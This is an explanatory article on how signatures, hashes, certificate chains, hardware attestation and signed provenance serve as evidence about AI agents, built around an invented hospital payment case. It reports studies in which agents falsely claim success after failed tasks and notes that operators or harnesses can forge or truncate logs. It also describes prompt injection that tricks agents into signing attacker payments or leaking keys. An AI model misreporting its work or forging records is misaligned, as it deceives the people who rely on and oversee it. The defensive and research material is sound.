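# Attestation, signed provenance and vouching as evidence about AI agents

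## What does it mean that an agent cannot forge evidence about itself?

An AI agent is an AI model together with software that lets it use tools to do things like send email, edit files and move money. Before giving an agent this access, people need evidence to decide whether to trust it. The agent's own account is the easiest evidence to get, but also the easiest to invent. Computer security offers other kinds of evidence, including digital signatures, certificates, hardware that reports which software it has loaded, and outside audits. Engineers developed most of these for websites, servers and people, and are now adapting them to agents.

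Suppose an agent asks a hospital for permission to pay the hospital's suppliers. It presents a log of 500 tasks that it finished without a fault, a certificate naming the firm that runs it, a hardware attestation (a statement, signed by a processor, of what software the machine has loaded), a four-month-old audit report, and vouches from three other agents (signed statements that this agent is reliable). The hospital's finance office has to judge whether the agent is fit for this job, and no item establishes that directly. The certificate identifies the firm, the hardware attestation describes the software, and the 500 tasks may have had nothing to do with invoices. Even if all five items are genuine, the office still has to infer from them whether the agent is fit. But first it has to determine whether they are genuine, which requires knowing who could have faked them.

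The person or firm that runs an agent is its *operator*. A *self-report* is any statement about an agent that comes from the agent, or from software that the agent or its operator controls. The log of 500 tasks is therefore a self-report even if the model wrote none of it. An *attester* is an outside party that signs a statement about an agent, and an *attestation* is a signed statement that something about the agent was true at a given time. The *relying party*, here the hospital, must decide from the evidence whether to trust the agent with something.

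*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the internet's reference document on checking distant machines, uses "relying party" in much the same way. It calls the machine under examination the "Attester", but "the examined machine" describes it better. It also separates trust, a choice that one party makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system that can inform the choice. Evidence bears only on trustworthiness, so the hospital can still turn away an agent whose evidence is all valid.

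Signing a self-report does not make it outside evidence. In Google's A2A protocol, which agents use to find and talk to one another, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" with its name, address and skills, and the publisher may sign the card. The signature shows that nobody has altered the card and ties it to the publisher's key. But no third party has checked the contents, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity*, and a dishonest operator can publish any card it likes.

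### Hashes, keys and signatures

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. If the hospital took a hash of the agent's log on Monday, it can use that hash on Friday to check whether the log has changed, but not whether the log was true to begin with.

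A party generates a *public key* and a *secret key* together as a linked pair. It keeps the secret key (many standards call it the private key) and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. This is safe because, in practice, nobody can work out the secret key from the public one.

A *digital signature* is a value that a computer calculates from a message, usually from the message's hash, and a secret key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification, says that only the holder of the secret key can generate the signature, and that anyone can verify it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone who could use the secret key signed exactly this text. The hospital relies on certificates to learn whose key it is. The standard also warns that the security of the whole system depends on keeping the key secret, and that following the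 standard does not make a particular product secure.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across several organisations, has each participant sign the records of its own agents' actions. According to the framework, the signature proves only that the participant committed itself to the record's accuracy, not that the action happened.

### The model, the software around it, and the operator

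"The agent cannot forge this" does not distinguish between three parties with different powers, and evidence that one of them cannot forge may be easy for another to forge. The three are the model, which produces text, including requests for actions; the *harness* or runtime, which is the software that runs the model, carries out its requests and usually writes the log; and the operator. They are often in different places. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) assumes a broadly usual arrangement in which a vendor hosts the model, while the harness and tools run on infrastructure that the operator controls and the vendor cannot see into.

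If the engineers have done their work, the model is the least able of the three to forge evidence. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design in which the model and every process it starts are untrusted, and a separate program with its own privileges holds the signing keys in secure hardware. Each signature is valid only for one website address, which the harness, not the model, takes from the live connection. The model can therefore request an action, but it can't sign anything itself or make a signature valid for a different site. Nor can it produce the hospital's certificate or the hardware attestation. It can still write "I checked this invoice against the order" without having checked anything, and the harness will record the sentence in the log. If its tools can reach the folder where the log is stored, it can edit the log as well.

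Even if a model cannot hold a key, it may be able to get things signed with it. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) separates two research questions: whether an agent can use a key without extracting it, and whether the system stops a manipulated agent from signing something that nobody authorised. An attacker can plant instructions in text the model will read, such as a tool's description, and the model then requests a signature on the attacker's payment. The signature is valid, and the key never leaves the hardware. To prevent this, the design restricts signing to a document fixed in advance and sends the request to a human if no such document exists.

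The harness can forge the log more easily than the model can, because the harness writes it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in every one. To test what a seal adds, the researchers gave one harness a hash chain over its own record, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, and made the harness write falsely during 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it inserted a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28. These records misrepresented the model, and even an honest model cannot correct a record that it does not write. A record can also be wrong without any malice, since an ordinary bug in the harness can drop an entry.

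The operator can do nearly everything that the other two can. It owns the machines, chooses and configures the harness, and usually holds the signing keys, so it can sign records even when the model has no access to a key. In the hospital's case, the operator could invent a log of 500 tasks that never took place and sign it with the key named in the certificate. Both the signature and the certificate would be valid. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, describes the problem with such records as "the witness is also the suspect", because every field comes from the software whose trustworthiness is in doubt, and the signature shows which key signed the record, not what was running.

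Which forger matters depends on who is checking the evidence. The operator's own security staff have good reason to worry about the model and the harness separately. An outsider like the hospital mostly does not, because it would lose the same money whether the model, the harness or the operator had forged the evidence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent and the team that runs it as a single audited party, and counts as independent only those records written by someone outside that party's control. That seems the right default for a relying party. The hospital gains little from an assurance that "the agent has no access to the keys" if the operator has them.

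The five items look rather different once the operator is the suspect:

| Item | Who produces it | What a forger would need | Does the operator already have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of 500 clean tasks | The harness, on the operator's machines | Write access to the log, and the operator's signing key if the log carries a signature | Yes |
| Certificate naming the operator | An outside issuer | The issuer's secret key, or a way to deceive the issuer's checks | No |
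| Hardware attestation | A processor, using a key that its manufacturer endorses | The key inside the chip, or a flaw in the chip | No, but it may own the chip |
| Audit report, four months old | An outside auditor | The auditor's signing key, or the auditor's consent to a false report | No |
| Vouches from three agents | Three other agents or their operators | Those agents' signing keys, or control of the agents | Only if it runs them too |

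A "no" in the last column is sometimes uncertain. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a checker may reasonably trust a machine on its own premises but distrust an identical one that belongs to someone else. Sokolov makes the related point that hardware attestation shifts the need for trust, since the relying party must now trust the manufacturer. The vouches are even weaker evidence than the table suggests if the hospital cannot find out who runs the three agents.

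### The assumption inside "cannot forge"

A party cannot forge an item of evidence if producing a false one that passes the relying party's checks would require a secret, a machine or a person's consent that the party lacks. The secret is typically a signing key, the machine might be a genuine processor with the manufacturer's key inside it, and the consent might be an auditor's or a manager's. The claim that evidence cannot be forged has no definite meaning unless it specifies who the forger would be and what they lack. Cryptography makes a signature infeasible to produce without the key, but the relying party still has to check or assume where the key is and who can use it.

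*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) states the assumption unusually openly. In its scheme, each service that an agent calls signs a receipt for the call with the service's own key and publishes it, encrypted, in a public log, where the agent's owner can find and read it. The owner is the party the agent works for, and the operator is the party whose machines it runs on. The paper assumes an adversary who fully controls the agent, the operator's machines and network, and all the operator's own records, and who can submit anything to the public log, but who lacks the services' signing keys and the owner's decryption key. Neither the agent nor its operator can therefore forge a receipt, because any forgery they submit will fail the signature check. For the hospital, the equivalent would be receipts from the banks through which the agent had made earlier payments.

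Figuera's conclusion depends on what he assumes the adversary cannot do. An adversary who steals one service's key can forge that service's receipts until someone revokes the key. A service that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt with its own key, so Figuera also assumes that at least one of the services is honest. He acknowledges that no services were issuing such receipts when he wrote, so the hospital could not have asked for them.

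Assumptions about who holds a key also fail in ordinary ways. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures according to which 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, the passwords by which programs identify themselves to a service. If ten agents share a key, its use shows only that one of the ten made the request, and any of them can pass for the others. The strength of the assumption also depends on where the key is stored. At the lowest level in *Agent Authenticator*, the key is in ordinary storage with no hardware isolation, and at the highest it is in a part of the processor that also isolates the agent's code. Signatures from the two levels can look alike, though the assumption behind them is much weaker at the lowest. Even a careful design such as *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* does not cover a compromised operating-system kernel or physical attacks on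 the device that stores the key, so its "cannot" does not apply to anyone capable of either.

Consent is harder to verify than a key. A flaw known as MCPoison, which the same paper describes, affected a programming tool that asked its user to approve a configuration once and afterwards recognised it by name. An attacker could change the contents after the approval and have the new command run under it. The attacker did not have to fake consent, because the tool applied a real approval to something the user had never seen. An agent can also record consent without independent evidence that anyone gave it. Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which an agent emails a document to an outside address and logs that a person confirmed it in the chat window. The server that issues permissions has a complete log for the period, but the log contains no permission for that email. The agent's own software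 wrote the record of the chat confirmation, and could have done so with nobody at the keyboard. To fake an entry in the server's log, someone would need control of the server or the person's signed-in account.

Non-repudiation, which means that nobody can later deny a record, sounds stronger than unforgeability. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) extends it to agents. For a chosen class of actions, such as file changes or messages, every action must have an entry that no party, including the agent and its operator, can later deny or alter without a checker noticing. The paper lists a hash chain as one way to achieve this. The 28 falsified runs suggest that a chain the harness keeps over its own record would not be enough, because it protects whatever the harness wrote, including false entries. Non-repudiation is therefore useful only if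 someone other than the party under suspicion was writing the record, or at least watching, at the time.

Even when evidence can't be forged, the agent or its operator can still choose what to hand over. Figuera calls the worst version of this the suppression attack. An agent that acts without calling any participating service generates no receipts, so its owner can't tell whether it acted or sat idle. The hospital faces a milder version, because an operator whose agent finished 500 tasks cleanly and botched another 40 can send evidence of only the 500 without forging anything.

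## Why does an agent's own log count for less than an outsider's statement?

A clean log helps the hospital only if unfit agents seldom have one. The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on this. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should leave the hospital's opinion where it was, and a higher ratio should raise its confidence more. The calculation uses odds, so a confidence of 50% becomes 1 to 1 and one of 80% becomes 4 to 1:

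odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the evidence if the agent is fit ÷ probability if it is unfit)

In an invented example, the hospital starts out 50% confident that an agent is fit for the job. If 95% of fit agents and 90% of unfit ones have a clean log, fit agents are about 1.06 times as likely to have one (0.95 ÷ 0.90), and seeing a clean log raises the hospital's confidence to 51.4%. If the agent instead has a signed statement from an outside party that tests agents on invoices, and that party signs for 95% of fit agents and 10% of unfit ones, the ratio is 9.5 and confidence rises from 50% to 90.5%.

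Fit agents do equally well on both, so the difference in strength between the two kinds of evidence comes entirely from the unfit ones. If the outside party signed for every agent whose operator paid, its statement would have a ratio of 1 and be even weaker evidence than the log. With these numbers, a bad log is also more informative than a good one. Only 5% of fit agents have a log that shows faults, against 10% of unfit ones, so such a log lowers the hospital's estimate that the agent is fit from 50% to 33.3%.

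A log of 500 tasks without a fault would be strong evidence if it were certainly true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fit agent botches one task in 1,000, an unfit one botches one in 100, and each task succeeds or fails independently. A fit agent then gets through 500 tasks cleanly 61% of the time and an unfit one 0.7% of the time, a ratio of about 92. But if one operator in five would hand over a clean log whatever had happened, the ratio falls to 3.3. If nine in ten would, it falls to 1.07, close to the ratio in the first example, which assumed that 90% of unfit agents have a clean log.

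A longer log doesn't solve the problem. If one operator in five is willing to cheat, a clean log of 5,000 tasks has a likelihood ratio of only 1.03. Even a fit agent would almost certainly fail at least one of that many tasks, so nearly every clean log of that length is false.

### What a hash chain protects

Operators can make a log harder to alter by chaining its entries together with hashes:

1. The software writes the first entry and calculates its hash.
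2. It writes the second entry with the first entry's hash inside it, and calculates the hash of the whole.
3. It continues in the same way, so each new hash depends on every earlier entry.
4. It signs the latest hash, often together with the date and the number of entries.

To check the log, the hospital recalculates every hash. If someone changed entry 212 last week and did nothing else, the entry's new hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 213, and the check fails.

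Whoever holds the signing key can get round this. They can change entry 212, recalculate its hash and those of the 288 entries after it, and sign the new final hash. This takes a computer less than a second, and the new chain will pass. The hospital can catch the change only if somebody outside the operator's control kept an old hash. If the hospital received the latest hash on 1 March, the operator can't alter anything from before that date without causing a mismatch. Publishing the hashes in a public log that nobody can delete from lets many readers make the same check, and makes it harder for an operator to show different histories to different customers.

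A chain also protects false entries, as the 28 falsified runs showed. An event that the software never recorded leaves no gap, because each entry links only to the entry before it. Cutting off the last 40 entries also leaves a valid chain, and a reader can't detect the cut without knowing how many entries there should be. An operator could write all 500 entries in one evening, before sending anyone a hash.

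Many agent systems do not seem to go even this far. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works relevant to recording what agents do. None of the descriptions of recording systems it reviewed established that the system would expose tampering or supply an outside attestation. As described, the systems write to a log that the agent's operator could edit, truncate or reorder. Wang and colleagues consider this adequate for debugging, where people read logs they produced themselves, but inadequate for audits, where the logs come from someone else. They chose the works by following citations from fifteen starting points and relied on published descriptions, so some systems may have protections that the survey missed.

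The survey also separates the parts of a log by how they came about. The harness can record directly that the agent queried the invoice database. Someone has to infer afterwards whether the result influenced the agent's decision to pay. The weakest parts are the agent's own declarations, such as a claim that it paid because the invoice matched the order.

### How often agents misreport their work

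Even an honest operator with a sound harness will record false statements if the agent makes them. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, measured how often agents claim success after failing. They took saved runs from two benchmarks (standard sets of automatically graded tasks) and noted whether the agent's final message claimed success. They then re-ran each benchmark's grading program on the files the agent had left. They counted a claim as false only if this second grading confirmed the failure, so that an error in the original score would not be mistaken for a misreport.

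On 97 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, the first five models tested each made between 17 and 55 confirmed false claims, and three newer models each made between 4 and 13. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the most, 55, but about half of those were less serious because there was no concrete defect behind them. They were typically statements that every check had passed when the agent's own figures fell short.

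The other benchmark, Terminal-Bench, consists of command-line tasks with no partial credit, so its results are easier to interpret. The table shows how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic reported a failed run as a success. The last column shows the highest likelihood ratio that a claim of success could have, assuming the agent claims success after every successful run.

| Model | Failed runs | Reported as successes | Share | Highest possible ratio |
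|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51 | 32 | 62.7% | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 24 | 14 | 58.3% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 16 | 47.1% | 2.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35 | 11 | 31.4% | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 5 | 25.0% | 4.0 |

None of these is close to the 9.5 of the invented outside statement. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both did better than their predecessors, but only the two GPT models have 95% confidence intervals that don't overlap. The runs came from a public leaderboard, so the researchers did not control the harness or its settings. The method also cannot show that an agent knew its report was false, though a relying party loses just as much from a sincere mistake.

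*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found a higher rate on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, where database contents show what the agent did. Among agent designs that explicitly announce completion, 75.8% of failures came with a false claim of success. The rate was higher on easier tasks because agents claimed to have finished after very little exploration.

Asking another model to read the log doesn't solve the problem. In the same work, models acting as judges took a long, complicated series of actions as a sign of success, even when the agent had only read data and changed nothing. Sediqin and colleagues report that no set-up of judges scored above 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

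Developers publish findings about their own models in system cards, which accompany new releases. Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) that the model was much less likely than any earlier one to leave flawed code unreported. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, describes six recurring kinds of failure from 886 sessions of internal use, including guesses presented as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. A system card is a developer's account of its own product, so its admissions probably deserve more weight than its claims of improvement, for the same reason that an agent's log is more informative when it records failure than when it records success.

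### Unchecked claims in a market

When many agents compete for work, unchecked claims also affect which agents are on offer. The economist George Akerlof described the mechanism in 1970, using the used-car market. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only the price of an average car. Owners of good cars then keep them off the market. This lowers the average quality, so buyers offer even less and more owners withdraw their better cars.

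In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Mittal (2026) applies this argument to agents that advertise their skills to one another. If a particular wording earned agents more trust, every operator would use it, including those with unreliable agents, because wording is free. It would then stop earning extra trust. Advertisements therefore can't separate good agents from bad, so every claim ends up with a likelihood ratio of 1, and callers give every agent the trust that an average one deserves. Mittal concludes that no operator in this market will pay to make an agent reliable, because the operator would get nothing back for it.

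The outcome changes if a false claim is expensive to sustain. Mittal writes *g* for what an operator gains by passing off an unreliable agent as reliable, and *c* for the extra cost of keeping up the pretence through tests and repeated dealings. Honest claims become the best policy when *c* is greater than *g*. Suppose the hospital's contract is worth £40,000 more to the operator if the hospital believes the agent is reliable. Inventing a log might take an afternoon, so *c* is tiny. But if the hospital keeps slipping in invoices whose correct treatment it already knows, the operator may have to secretly hire people to do the agent's work, which could easily cost more than £40,000. The tests must also cost honest operators no more than *g*, or they will not take them.

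Reputation can raise *c* as well. Mittal puts the loss from eventual exposure at roughly

δ ÷ (1 − δ) × *p* × *g*

where *p* is the chance of detection in each period and δ is how much the operator values next period's income relative to this period's. If δ is 0.9, a detection chance of just over 11% is enough to make the loss exceed *g*. If δ is 0.5, even certain detection only brings the loss level with *g*. Reputation therefore does little to restrain an operator that plans to disappear after one contract and return under another name.

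Mittal offers proofs and an illustrative simulation but no new measurements. The simulation uses chosen values, including a reliability of 55% for bad agents and 92% for good ones, so the collapse it produces is not evidence about real markets. The proofs also assume that each operator knows how reliable its agent is, yet Mittal describes the typical fault as a sincere mistake by an agent that is confident and wrong. The threat of a penalty can't deter an operator that doesn't know its agent is bad, although a test would still expose the agent.

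### What the log is still good for

The hospital should still ask for the log, because it holds detail that no attester has. An auditor might have watched the agent for a week, but the log can show, for every task, which invoice the agent opened, what the database returned and what the agent did next. If a supplier receives the same payment twice, the audit report will not help find the step that went wrong.

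Detailed logs can also show things that a score doesn't. Sediqin and colleagues used the saved logs from Agents' Last Exam to trace where correct answers had come from. They found no traceable computation behind the answer in 10 of the 21 passing runs they could assess for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 1 of 22 for Claude Opus 5. To test the method, they planted correct answers in runs that it had cleared. It caught 36 of the 38 planted answers that simply appeared in the run, but only 2 of the 45 that a script had written. An operator who knew how the check worked could probably produce a log that passes.

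A log is stronger evidence when an outsider can repeat part of it. Sediqin and colleagues ran the grading programs five times on the same saved files and got the same verdict every time, so a reader with the files does not have to take the recorded score on trust. On Terminal-Bench, regrading changed 16 recorded passes to failures. Regrading can show that the files deserve the grade, but not that the agent produced them. Running the agent again is a different test, and the result can change even if nobody lied. On Terminal-Bench, 68 of the 180 recorded passes were not repeated in all five runs.

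A log is also stronger evidence when a counterparty signs the same entry, as the services do in Figuera's scheme. Hardware can tie an entry to the software that wrote it, but a counterparty has its own record of the event. If the log shows a payment of £2,310 against an invoice and the bank has signed a matching record, that signature confirms the payment but not that the agent was right to make it.

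The hospital does not need to check all 500 entries this way. If one entry in ten were false, all 20 entries in a random sample would match the banks' records only about 12% of the time, and all 40 in a larger sample about 1% of the time. Sampling the log will not find payments that the operator left out, so the hospital also has to start from the banks' records and look for each payment in the log.

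## What do signatures, certificate chains and signed provenance prove?

A bank's signed record of a payment helps the hospital only if the hospital can tell that the bank signed it. The hospital checks this with arithmetic, and the same check applies to a certificate, an agent's identity document or a record of how someone built a piece of software.

### Signing and checking a message

RSA is one of the methods in NIST's signature standard. In this toy version, the bank's public key is a pair of numbers, 33 and 3, and its secret key is 7. The bank wants to sign a message whose hash is 4:

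1. The bank raises the hash to the power of its secret key: 4⁷ = 16,384.
2. It divides the result by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. This is the signature, which it sends with the message.
3. The hospital calculates the hash of the message that arrived and gets 4.
4. It raises the signature to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, also 4.
5. The two numbers match, so the hospital accepts the signature.

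Real systems use much longer hashes and reformat them before signing, but the principle is the same. If someone changes the amount in transit, the hash of the message changes, perhaps to 9. The signature still gives 4, so the check fails. To sign the altered message, the attacker needs the private key, 7. With a public key this small, they can work it out. They factor 33 into 3 × 11, calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and find the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20, which is 7. Real keys replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to factor one with today's computers.

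Cryptographers call a signature scheme unforgeable if an attacker has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a message the key holder never signed, even after choosing any number of other messages for the holder to sign. This protection depends on the secret key staying secret.

Under the definition, a signature obtained through planted instructions is not a forgery, and neither is a copied one, though both matter for agents. If the bank once signed "pay £2,310", anyone can resend it with the same valid signature, unless the message contains something that should appear only once, such as a payment number.

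### A chain from a root key to the agent

The hospital also needs the right public key. If an impostor signs a message and sends their own public key with it, the signature will match. The hospital can guard against this with a certificate, which is a statement, signed by someone else, that a particular key belongs to a particular party. To check the certificate, the hospital needs that signer's public key, and may need another certificate for it, and so on until it reaches a key it already trusts, called the *root key*.

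Suppose that an invented firm, Larch Systems, runs the agent that wants to pay the hospital's suppliers. The chain has three links:

| Link | Who signs | What the certificate states | What the hospital checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root to issuer | The root authority | This key belongs to the issuer, which may certify firms | The signature matches the root key that the hospital already holds |
| Issuer to operator | The issuer | This key belongs to Larch Systems, which may certify its own agents | The signature matches the issuer's key, the issuer had permission to certify firms, and Larch is the firm in the contract |
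| Operator to agent | Larch Systems | This key belongs to Larch's invoice agent | The signature matches Larch's key, Larch had permission to certify agents, and the agent's name is one of Larch's |

The hospital also checks that each certificate in the chain is within its valid dates and that its signer hasn't withdrawn it. Certificates are public, so presenting one proves nothing about who is presenting it. The hospital therefore sends a new random number, which the agent's side must sign with the secret key that matches the last certificate.

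The permission checks are easy to overlook. An ordinary website certificate does not allow its owner to issue certificates for others, but in 2002 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike found that Internet Explorer did not enforce this rule. The owner of any certified website could issue a certificate for any other site, and the browser would accept it.

Even when every check succeeds, some links are more reliable than others. The hospital cannot check the root key against anything. It either decided beforehand to trust that key or accepted the choice of whoever made its software. The link from issuer to operator is only as reliable as the issuer's enquiries into Larch. The link from operator to agent is a self-report, because Larch can give the key to any agent it likes. A valid chain shows that whoever answered the hospital can use a key that Larch assigned to its invoice agent, and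 that the issuer was satisfied of Larch's identity.

### When an issuer signs a false certificate

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose root keys were in all the major browsers. In the summer of 2011 an intruder took control of its servers and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one valid for every google.com address. Someone then used that certificate to intercept Gmail users' traffic. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found about 300,000 affected internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran.

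Checking the chain more carefully would not have helped those users, since DigiNotar's own keys had signed the certificates. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not tell the public. The Google certificate became known only at the end of August, when a user in Iran reported a warning from the Chrome browser. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites could use. Browser makers removed DigiNotar's root keys, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September.

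Google had never been a customer of DigiNotar. Any authority that a browser trusted could certify any website, so a site's owner gained little by choosing a careful issuer. The hospital would face the same problem if it accepted many root keys. Suppose each authority independently has a 0.5% chance per year of signing a false certificate. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 39% if the hospital accepts 100 authorities and 1.5% if it accepts three.

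Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, published as a specification in 2013. A certificate authority sends each new web certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to add it, usually within a day. Browsers refuse certificates without these promises, and Chrome has done so for all new certificates since 2018. As with a hash chain, outsiders who keep old hashes can tell if a log's existing entries later change. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

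This makes false certificates easier to detect if someone checks the logs, but it doesn't prevent anyone from issuing them. The internet company Cloudflare runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without permission. They were in the public logs, but Cloudflare's monitoring did not raise an alarm, and the company learned of them from outsiders in September 2025. It found no sign that anyone had misused them. The certificates that a firm issues to its own agents usually chain to a private root key and appear in no public log, so the hospital could not search for false ones.

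### Where the agent's key is kept

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in dedicated hardware that would not release them. The intruder controlled servers that could send certificates to that hardware for signing, so they didn't need to take the keys.

If an agent can read its own signing key, an attacker who plants an instruction in an email may get the agent to send the key out. The attacker can then sign from another machine for as long as the hospital accepts the key, and the hospital's random-number check will succeed even though the agent is no longer involved. Keeping the key in separate hardware prevents this, because the attacker has to go through the agent or its machine for every signature and loses access once the operator cuts that connection. Anything the attacker signed before then remains valid.

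Many agents have no signing key. They present an API key or a *bearer token*, a piece of text that gives access to whoever holds it. *Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST identity specialists, warns that people often leave both unprotected in configuration files and logs. Among other remedies, it recommends tying each token to a secret key that the program must prove it holds with every request, so that a stolen token can't be used without the key.

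Another approach is to keep the long-lived credentials in a broker, a separate service that gives agents temporary ones. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, announced a public preview of such a service on 29 November 2026. According to ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場*, the original credentials stay inside the broker, and the agent's code receives only short-lived tokens for outside services that use OAuth, a common standard for giving one program limited access to another.

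However, the broker also supplies API keys, and a hijacked agent could leak one as easily as if it had found it in a file. ITmedia also reports that the user approves access once and the broker then renews the tokens automatically. This saves the user from repeated requests, but a hijacked agent would presumably also keep receiving new tokens until someone noticed.

### How agents are identified now

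Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things that "agent identity" can refer to: the trained model, the agent as somebody has configured it, the *workload* (the particular program running on a particular machine), and the authority that a person or firm has delegated to the agent. A scheme that identifies one of these may give no information about the other three.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open specification for identifying workloads. Each workload has a name, such as spiffe://larch.example/invoice-agent. An identity server checks properties of the running program before giving it a signed certificate or token with that name. SPIFFE recommends certificates wherever possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can use it to impersonate the workload.

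The first part of the name, larch.example, is the *trust domain*, and only an authority within that domain can sign a valid document for it. The relying party keeps a separate set of root keys for each domain. If it has no set for the domain in the name, SPIFFE requires it to treat the workload as untrusted. An intruder who captured another firm's authority therefore could not create a valid document for Larch's agent, which avoids the worst effect of the DigiNotar breach. But Larch runs the authority for its own domain, so its agents' names are still Larch's own claims. As Otsuka and colleagues note, the document also authenticates only the running program and does not guarantee what the program will do next.

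AWS is previewing a version in which it assigns the identities itself. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* reported in December 2026 that the preview lets firms tell apart agents that share one set of permissions. AWS bases each identity on information from the service that runs the workload, and its activity log can attribute actions to individual workloads. Agents can identify themselves to services outside AWS with SPIFFE certificates or tokens. This would be an improvement for the hospital, because AWS, rather than Larch, would confirm which of Larch's workloads had made a request, though Larch would still decide what software to put in that workload. The preview covers only two of AWS's services for running software.

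Web Bot Auth is instead meant to let websites recognise the companies behind automated visitors. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the agent's provider publishes its public keys at a standard web address. The agent signs each request and includes a pointer to those keys, which the website fetches to check the signature. The working group's draft dates from September 2026 and is not yet a finished standard.

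Websites have good reason to want a way to verify agents' identities. According to Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?*, DataDome, which sells bot protection, found that agents with false identities got through unchallenged on roughly 80% of the sites it tested. A Web Bot Auth signature identifies the provider but does not establish whether the user authorised a particular action.

*Verifiable credentials* could fill part of that gap. These are signed sets of claims that the holder keeps and presents when needed. Indicio, a company that sells them, proposes keeping a person's secret key on their phone while the agent runs elsewhere. If the person wants a flight for no more than $1,500, the agent asks the phone for a signed mandate that covers one amount, one seller and one transaction, so nobody can reuse it for another purchase. The agent could also prove, without revealing its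 spending limit, that it has authority to pay the ticket price.

Most of this is still only planned. Biometric Update reports that Indicio has demonstrated an agent checking a human's credential, but that the goal of having two unfamiliar agents identify each other and establish what authority they hold has not yet been reached. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin have built a prototype in which agents from different organisations use such credentials to establish trust. In both designs, the seller also has to decide which credential issuers to trust, much as a browser maker decides which root keys to include.

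A signature on a mandate also doesn't show who approved it. Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the biometrics company iProov, told a conference in 2026 that a password or a passkey (a sign-in key stored on a device) cannot show whether a person or their agent authorised an action. His company's answer is to require a live face, as Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* describes. He was promoting his company's product, but his objection applies to any key that an agent can use without the key owner's involvement.

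NIST has not yet decided which of these schemes to recommend. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April and drew about 650 emailed responses. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, says more respondents wanted to extend existing standards than to replace them.

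The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), summarizes the comments and invites further feedback, but a draft project description is still to come. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk listed for November, describes a planned project to demonstrate how to identify agents and control their access. The hospital therefore can't yet ask Larch to comply with a NIST standard for agent identity, but it can ask for the older standards that NIST recommends building on, including SPIFFE and OAuth.

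### Who built the software, and from what

Even after the hospital identifies the workload, it doesn't know what code is inside. Larch's developers write source code, and a build service turns it into the package that runs. If a developer signs the package, the signature shows that someone used the developer's key to sign it. The developer may have built it on an infected laptop, or from different code than Larch showed its auditor. To address this, the build service can produce *signed provenance*, a record of what it built and how, which the service itself signs.

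SLSA, a set of standards for such records, has three levels for builds:

| Level | What it requires | Whom the relying party has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | A record of how somebody built the package, possibly unsigned | Whoever wrote the record |
| Build L2 | A hosted build service that authenticates the record | The service, and every developer who can influence the build |
| Build L3 | A service that also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing keys out of their reach | The service |

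Sigstore, a free signing system, lets developers sign without storing a long-term key. The build service gives each job a token identifying its project and workflow (the scripted series of steps). The job creates a new pair of keys and sends the public one to Sigstore with the token. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate valid for ten minutes. The job then signs the record, enters the signature in a public log and discards the secret key, so nobody can steal the key later. However, a thief who obtains the token during the build can sign as the project.

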